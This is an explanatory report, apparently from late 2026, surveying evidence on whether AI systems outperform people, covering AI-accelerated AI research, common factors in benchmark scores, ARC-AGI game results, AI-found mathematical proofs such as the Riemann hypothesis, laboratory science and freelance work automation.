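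METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees in a separate test of real office work. But METR's update also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

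METR's staff are specialists, and most adults couldn't design a useful test for an AI system either. These results are therefore stronger evidence against AI outsmarting experts than against it outsmarting most humans.

### Whether AI research could supply what is missing

If AI systems speed up AI research enough, today's gaps in ability may not last. After investigating this inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

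Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

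Two other pieces of evidence make a large effect plausible. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and had them spend eight hours making a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic also said its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the code was as good as before, this implied more than twice the research output per person, though some of his colleagues disagree.

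Anthropic's acceleration may have come from large-scale reasoning training, which gave OpenAI a similar gain earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. If reasoning training explains Anthropic's doubling, the doubling is weak evidence about AI doing research. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

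OpenAI's records provide evidence from a different stage of training. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. If the model gave the correct next fragments the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

A model's loss falls as it gives correct fragments a higher probability. A model that gave every correct fragment a 50% chance would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct fragment rose by 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

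AI-assisted research could have caused this, but so could a backlog of ordinary research. The forum user gw notes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI may then have solved the problem, applied two years of human research at once and trained larger models on computing power it already had.

Lower loss doesn't necessarily bring the missing abilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and work as assistants. Two broad indexes of capability didn't show the sudden change seen in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggest a possible reason: models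 differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could cause the two kinds of measure to diverge.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, divides this feedback loop into three links. Better models must do more research work, that work must increase the total research effort despite the shortage of chips for experiments, and the extra effort must produce better models. He thinks METR's findings considerably strengthen the case for the first link. They support the second less, because chips could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this.

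METR's main estimate covers well-specified tasks, where present methods are already strongest. Whether AI research can also produce continual learning or better judgement depends on what kind of discovery they require. Genewein and colleagues observe that past gains in efficiency came mostly from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. AI agents are well suited to finding small changes because a quick experiment can show whether each one helps. If continual learning needs a few hundred such changes, it could arrive soon. Some experiments will still be slow. To test whether a system keeps improving through six months in an office, researchers must either wait six months or build a convincing simulation of the office.

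## Whether strength in one field carries over to others

Digital intelligences might gain the abilities they lack in science years before those they lack in politics. Their chances of outsmarting most humans across these fields therefore depend on whether success in one tends to bring success in the others.

Suppose a system has a 70% chance of becoming superior in each of the four fields. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of becoming superior in all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If a single ability decides all four outcomes, the chance is 70%, because the system succeeds or fails in every field together. The chance could also be zero, because the four 30% chances of failure add up to 120%, which is enough for every possible outcome to include at least one failure. This might happen if training for one field always damaged performance in another.

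The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 60% chance that developers find a training method that works almost everywhere and gives the system a 95% chance in each field. Without it, the chance in each is 32.5%. Each field still has an overall chance of 70%, but the chance of all four is now

0.6 × 0.95⁴ + 0.4 × 0.325⁴ ≈ 49%.

Success in one field would also raise the chance of success in a second from 70% to 83%, because it would suggest that developers had found the method. Two forecasters who agree on the chance of success in each field can therefore disagree widely on the chance of success in all four.

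### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, was responsible.

Researchers measure how much a set of tests has in common by looking for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If *K* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, this sum, called the first principal component, accounts for a share of the variation equal to

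(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*.

If twelve tests all had correlations of 0.4 with each other, their first principal component would explain 45% of the variance in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual figure for people at 40–60%. He also says that *g*, the general factor behind test scores, is a strong predictor of job performance and educational attainment, and that different sets of tests rank people almost identically on it.

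Psychologists still disagree about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy, and others have linked it to the speed or efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that no single ability was needed to explain the pattern, because scores would also rise and fall together if each test drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with other tests. Abilities may also help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns more history. In these last two accounts, *g* summarises a person's abilities without causing them.

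### A common factor in AI scores

The same methods work on AI if each model counts as a person taking the tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Most later studies found one dominant factor. They include Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's paper, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

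| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2023 | 591 | 12 | one factor: 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, March 2026 | 156 | 10 | one factor: 75% |
| Krakauer, April 2026 | 19 | 5 | one factor: 90% |
| Zhu, data from July 2026 | 96 (some are one model at different settings) | 12 | one factor: 79% |

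AI scores seem to have more in common than human ones. Zhu's study is the most useful here because four of its twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and banking support. These four did not form a separate factor. The average of a model's other eleven scores explained 77% of the variation between models on a work benchmark that Zhu held back, and a three-factor version explained 81%. A model's rank on mostly academic tests is therefore a good guide to its rank on simulated work. None of the benchmarks involves winning votes or trading against other investors.

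### What the common factor leaves open

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which can create a common factor in test scores even if no skill carries over. Suppose one team at a company collects better programming data every year while another collects better biology data. Scores in the two subjects will rise together with each new model, even though neither team's work helped the other.

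To allow for this, Zhu removed the part of each score that a model's release date could predict. The first factor's share then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, by a measure that counts only variation common to the benchmarks. The fall is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop, but a large common factor remained. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar adjustment for model scale, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

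What remains of the factor may come from shared training methods. Krakauer points out that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. A company that pays for better data in mathematics, coding and science will improve all three scores, but it has no reason to expect better results in other subjects. The factor may also be weakening. In Krakauer's data it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. The second figure is weak evidence because it rests on only four models.

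A more basic problem with using the factor as evidence for broad superiority is that these studies rescale every benchmark so that the average model scores zero, which discards any information about how models compare with people. Suppose every model could outperform all mathematicians but none could negotiate as well as a beginner. If the models ranked in the same order on both skills, the common factor would still be very strong. The factor shows that AI abilities tend to rise together, but they could still pass the human level decades apart.

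### From tasks with answers to tasks without

Reinforcement learning has a bigger advantage on checkable tasks when the tasks are harder. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in a hundred attempts. A perfect checker picks out the one correct answer, and the developer trains the model to produce more like it. A judge who wrongly approves 5% of the bad answers will pick out the correct one and about five bad ones, so most of the answers the model learns from will be wrong. Proof checkers almost never approve a bad answer, but people judging ten-year business plans probably approve far more than 5% of the bad ones.

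*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) argues that today's reasoning models can automate any field that they already know enough about and that has an exact measure of correctness. The foundation says human reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by knowledge of a field. That seems to overstate human ability, since someone who knows no law will usually reason badly about a contract. For politics and long-term investment, the need for an exact measure of correctness is the bigger obstacle.

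Gains on checkable tasks could still carry over to other tasks. Learning to break a proof into steps and look for its own mistakes would also help a model write a policy proposal. METR's finding in November 2026 that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks is consistent with this, but developers also train models on human ratings, so the improvement may not have come from training on mathematics and code. Researchers could test this more cleanly by giving only one of two copies of a model extra training on checkable problems, then having experts compare the copies' work on tasks without an answer key.

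Evidence from actual use is less encouraging. Even the two models that led Epoch AI's capability index in November 2026 failed the test of office work that Hong reported. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats persuasion as a rare chance to compare tests of a "fuzzy" skill with results outside the laboratory. It argues that models that out-persuade experts in experiments have had no visible effect on elections. If that is right, a system can acquire the part of a skill that a test measures without the rest of what the job requires.

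### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

Another way to test for general ability is to give a system problems unlike any it has met. Chollet designed his puzzle test, now called ARC-AGI, to do this. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since released harder versions.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people with no special training, who took about five minutes each on average. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people attempted each puzzle and at least two solved it. A puzzle could therefore count as solvable by humans even if eight out of ten people failed it, and a typical adult might not get full marks.

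The winner of the 2025 contest, which requires entries to run on limited hardware, scored 24%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified by December 2025, scored 37.6%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest winner scored 91.25% a year later.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible moves, but isn't given instructions or told how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts on 414 candidate games, typically spending about seven minutes on each.

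The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, it earns (*h*/*a*)², with a cap for unusually quick solutions. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that needs five times as many earns 4%, at which point the official test cuts it off. Later levels count for more. The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so it is a higher standard than the performance of a typical member of the public.

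ARC Prize reports results from two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, called the provider adapter, uses features the model's developer designed to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

With the standard setup, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, so its makers were puzzled that it did so badly at simple games. In *How enabling two settings tripled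 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed much of the poor performance to memory. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score.

The next models did far better. The September scores below are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later ones are from Faisal.

| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
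| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not given |

The standard setup is better for comparing models, because every developer's model gets the same help. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. In that setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games. People were still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while human players received about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they completed.

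### How general the new skill is

These results weaken the objection that models can only repeat patterns from their training data. They are weaker evidence of broad superiority if developers prepared their models for this kind of test. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained only numbers, yet the model correctly called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta, so it had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training. Because the answers can be checked, a developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the private games different from the public ones.

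Preparation can raise scores without making a system more general. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. That is close to Opus 4.5's score a year earlier, but no one would use a model that small to draft a budget. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a larger system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, on the contests' public leaderboards. Its agents test guesses about each game with short runs of moves and save confirmed rules to files, so they can adapt without changing their weights. Frieder attributes the scores to many design and training choices rather than any one component, and a team would have to make at least some of those choices again for a different kind of work.

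The benefit of such design can be very uneven, as an early experiment by the foundation shows. Researchers built scaffolds after seeing three of the public games, and the foundation then tried the scaffolds on the rest. A scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one unfamiliar game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

Marcus, who wants AI to use explicit rules, was pleased to see GPT-6 Astra write down the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game in a compact notation of its own. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says that nobody knows how robust this ability is, and he expects the model to do best where answers can be verified. ARC-AGI-3 can't show how well the model does elsewhere, because success in its games can be verified too. Their rules never change, and each game ends when the player wins. A negotiator,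 by contrast, may work out the other side's strategy and then find that they have changed it.

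## Science and mathematics

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. The evidence from laboratories is much weaker, largely because experiments are slow and people still do most of them.

### Why mathematics suits AI

A proof goes from accepted assumptions to a conclusion in steps, each of which must follow from what came before. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, requires the author to write every step precisely enough for a fairly small program, called a kernel, to check it, so a wrong proof fails even if it is persuasive.

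Because computers can check mathematical work quickly, an AI system can try thousands of approaches and keep only those that work. A failed attempt wastes some computing time, but it uses no chemicals and doesn't require waiting for cells to grow. Quick checking also makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning.

Lean used to be too laborious for most research because people had to write out every small step, but this is changing quickly. Udinmwen reported in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026) that Claude put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days with limited human guidance.

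King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that all of science has the advantage that "nature is honest", whereas business rivals and political opponents may try to mislead.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* where the sum itself has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates the number of primes up to *x*, and the hypothesis limits the error in that estimate to about √*x* ln *x*/(8π). For *x* = 1 trillion, the error is at most about 1.1 million, out of 37.6 billion primes.

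In August 2026, Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a new result about the zeros. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. In his announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he had the idea of combining two methods that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting in the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline covers about six weeks and begins with an idea from a set of proofs that OpenAI had released in October.

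The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A computer check shows only that the code proves the theorem it states, so someone also has to check that the theorem is the right one. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is sound.

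All this took about a day. One checker got through the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof, as Yates notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Hardly anyone expected the result so soon. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao said the problem needed something beyond current AI and predicted that people and AI together might make progress around 2050, as Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. A week before the announcement, forecasts on Metaculus still pointed to 2035. So even excellent mathematicians are poor at predicting which checkable problems AI will remain unable to solve.

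### Two problems in computer science

The Unique Games Conjecture is the claim that some problems are hard even when a very poor answer is acceptable. Suppose a decorator has to paint every room in a huge building and has many colours to choose from. Each door has a rule that pairs the colours on its two sides. For example, a green kitchen requires a blue hall, and a red kitchen requires a yellow one. If some colour scheme obeys every rule, it's easy to find. The decorator picks a colour for one room, follows the rules from door to door, and starts again with another colour if they lead to a contradiction.

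This method soon goes wrong if even the best scheme breaks 1% of the rules. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is then NP-hard to find a scheme that obeys even 1% of the rules. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If he is right, it is also NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximation methods on many optimisation problems.

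OpenAI released an AI proof on 6 October 2026. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the proof came with a Lean certificate, and an advisory group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten had recommended its release. Human specialists were also working on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of the proof in September, and that he and two colleagues hurried to publish a milestone result of their own.

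Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for most of her career. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. She also said that it contains a "completely new bizarre code", a way of representing information, so the model had done more than combine familiar parts.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, from 2009, concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. If a quantum computer reads its input *T* times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, and no term multiplies more than 2*T* bits together. The conjecture is that if the value of such a polynomial varies enough over random inputs, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it, however many bits there are. If so, an ordinary computer could read that bit, work out the remaining polynomial, and repeat. For most random inputs, it could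 imitate the quantum computer this way without exponentially more reads.

The startup Physical Superintelligence built the system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026. The system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that experts have also read and understood it. He had blogged in 2019 about an earlier human attempt, which turned out to contain an error.

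### A broken signature scheme

AI also did well on a problem that experts had designed to be difficult. A digital signature lets a computer confirm, for example, that a software update comes from its maker. Large quantum computers would break the usual signature schemes, so the United States has been looking for replacements. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review.

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview found in 60 hours while working with one researcher, at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. A key with *n* bits of strength takes about 2ⁿ steps to break, so halving the strength of a 128-bit key cuts the number of steps from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

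HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, which is good evidence that the attack works. No company had deployed the scheme, so the attack endangered nobody's data. The search cost roughly $1,700 an hour, much more than one copy ordinarily costs to run, and it probably used many copies at once.

### How much the successes prove

These four results are part of a much longer list. Aaronson counted 372 in OpenAI's October release alone, while Williams counted 706 (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

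One of these results was a faster way to multiply two square grids of numbers. For grids with *n* rows, the method taught in school takes about *n*³ multiplications, and the new one takes about *n*^(9/4). At *n* = 10,000 this is a billion steps instead of a trillion, though the formula ignores constant factors that can make such methods useless in practice. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can have a smaller exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the proof than by the faster method, because a proof has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

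On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a simpler relative of the P ≠ NP problem. With proofs from both companies, the success is harder to attribute to one company's luck. Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the problem concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers. The proofs show that no formula-like procedure built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent efficiently. Anthropic's proof gives a somewhat stronger bound than OpenAI's.

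Nobody outside the companies knows how often their systems fail, so it is impossible to work out a success rate. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said they had tried other major problems "without success" (quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The missing rate matters less for a comparison with people, since mathematicians also fail at most of the famous problems they try.

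The human contribution varies too. Alpöge had been preparing for the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. AI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations also built on earlier human work. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) mentions that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's project, which competed with OpenAI's, followed a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. AI is therefore ahead of specialists working alone, but these cases don't show how far it would get without a person choosing the direction.

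### Laboratory science

King built two early "robot scientists". Adam, whose main results appeared in 2009, studied yeast. It stored competing hypotheses about what particular genes do, chose experiments that could distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots, and updated the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. Eve did something similar in the search for drugs, though its purpose was more to find compounds that worked than to produce explanations. Both worked on narrow subjects that people had chosen.

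Newer systems based on language models cover many more subjects, but people usually do the physical work. For example, Robin, a system that the non-profit FutureHouse first described in 2025, read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed helping certain cells in the eye to clear away waste. It then suggested drugs, which people tested on cells in dishes. Robin analysed the results and planned the next round of tests. It settled on ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which made the cells take up more waste than untreated cells did.

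The untreated cells are a control only for the drug's effect. No group of specialists had the same time and laboratory to look for a drug, so the experiment doesn't show whether Robin does this better than they would. No one has shown that ripasudil helps patients with the disease.

Google's Co-Scientist, in which several agents propose and criticise hypotheses, allows a more direct comparison with people. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Before they published the answer, they gave Co-Scientist the question, and within two days it proposed the same explanation. It couldn't have copied the answer, but it had an earlier paper by the team that contained an important part of it. The team's years of work also included the experiments that showed the explanation was right, which Co-Scientist didn't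 do.

The strongest results related to laboratory work are still predictions. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, as King notes, but people chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success.

### Where the work piles up

With AI, scientists can come up with ideas much faster than laboratories can test them. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

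Scientists estimated the hours saved themselves, and Google sells AI, so the estimates may be too high. Even if they are right, the gain is modest. Someone who does 40 hours' work in 33 is about 21% faster, provided nothing else holds her up.

Better thinking might not speed up science very much, because experiments would still take time. Suppose a project takes a year of thinking and a year of experiments. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project still takes a year, so the pace only doubles. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up for other splits between thinking and experiments, assuming the experiments get no faster.

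| Thinking as a share of the work | Overall speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | If thinking is instant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

Nearly all the work in pure mathematics is thinking, and AI can now do much of the checking too. Thinking is a small part of the work in a drug trial that has to follow patients for three years.

This calculation assumes that the number of experiments stays the same, but a better thinker may need fewer. If one hypothesis in twenty is right and a laboratory can test a hundred a year, it makes about five discoveries. If AI helps it choose hypotheses so that one in five is right, it makes about twenty. More hypotheses of the usual quality would only lengthen the queue for testing. The value of AI in experimental science therefore depends heavily on how well it chooses hypotheses, and a growing backlog suggests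 that its ability to choose them hasn't kept up with its ability to propose them.

Laboratories can also run experiments in parallel, or use robots to run them overnight. This would speed up a search through thousands of compounds, but not a study that has to wait for mice to age.

### Whether a solved problem is the right measure

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They said this harms mathematics because solving problems is only a proxy for understanding.

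Mathematicians care about the Riemann hypothesis partly because they have expected a proof to require new ideas. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said a proof would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If a system can prove the hypothesis without such ideas, a proof no longer guarantees the understanding that made the problem valuable.

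There is some evidence that this has happened. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to the way Deep Blue searched through chess moves, and says mathematicians have so far found nothing fundamentally new in its methods. Alpöge didn't publish a readable paper. He first gave the length of the full argument as more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he had padded it as a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000, which is still far more than anyone will read.

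The best reply is that people can work towards understanding a proof after it exists, and AI can help. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it proves the same theorems. He has also used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) offered a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*.

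Neither explanation is complete. Rubinstein's guide depends on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright, and Holtz doesn't derive one essential bound. But both appeared within two weeks. In an earlier case, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in May, and Quanta Magazine reports that people went further, substantially improving on the result within weeks.

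The medallists' objection is about what mathematics is for, and producing proofs faster can't settle it. The objection is weaker against the claim that AI can outsmart people, because a proof can be correct even if nobody enjoys reading it. The attack on HAWK had the same practical consequences for its designers whether or not it was enlightening.

### Which people AI has beaten

For precisely stated problems in pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI has surpassed the best individual experts working without it. Those experts had years or decades to solve the same problems and knew how valuable a solution would be, but hadn't found one. Yates thinks people will remember the Riemann proof as the moment AI overtook humans in what may be the hardest kind of mental work. However, Alessandro Maria Masullo has a separate draft proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI. If mathematicians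 can complete it, a person will have solved the problem independently, though Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

In cryptography, AI found an attack on the HAWK scheme that reviewers had missed. This is impressive, but it doesn't show that AI would find every such flaw. AlphaFold likewise beat experts at predicting protein shapes, but it can't do the rest of a biologist's job.

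No comparable result exists for experimental science as a whole. King thinks human scientists are still better at the practical side of experiments, much of which nobody has written down, and at recognising which questions are important rather than just solvable. He has spent decades automating the practical side, so he is well placed to judge it. Skill at choosing questions is harder to measure, because it may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

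Most adults aren't scientists, though, and couldn't propose a plausible drug for an eye disease or plan the tests. AI is therefore already well ahead of most people on the written and computational parts of research. It is behind on physical work, because a language model needs a robot or a person to use a pipette, which most adults could learn to do in an afternoon.

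## Economic work and running a business

Most paid work succeeds only if a client or employer accepts it, and several groups now test AI systems by roughly this standard. The systems' scores differ greatly from test to test, mainly because the tests cover different kinds of work and define success differently.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects that people had already completed for pay. Most came from experienced freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single jobs. The projects include animating an advertisement, drawing floor plans and arranging a song. On average they took people 28.9 hours and cost $633, although the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

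The system receives the client's brief and files and must return finished work without asking questions. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Of the failed projects, 46% had amateurish work and 36% had incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early. Some agents also returned corrupt files, or drew a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

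By July 2026 the best rate was about six times as high. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 scores 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scores 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1% at the time, but the difference hardly matters because, with only 240 projects, the 95% interval around either figure runs from roughly 12% to 21%. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the best rate is probably higher now.

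The later models also had more time and better tools. The first agents had one hour and little suitable software. By July, each system had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work until the work was good enough or the money ran out. But Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first agents and still scored only 3.75%, so the models must have improved a lot too.

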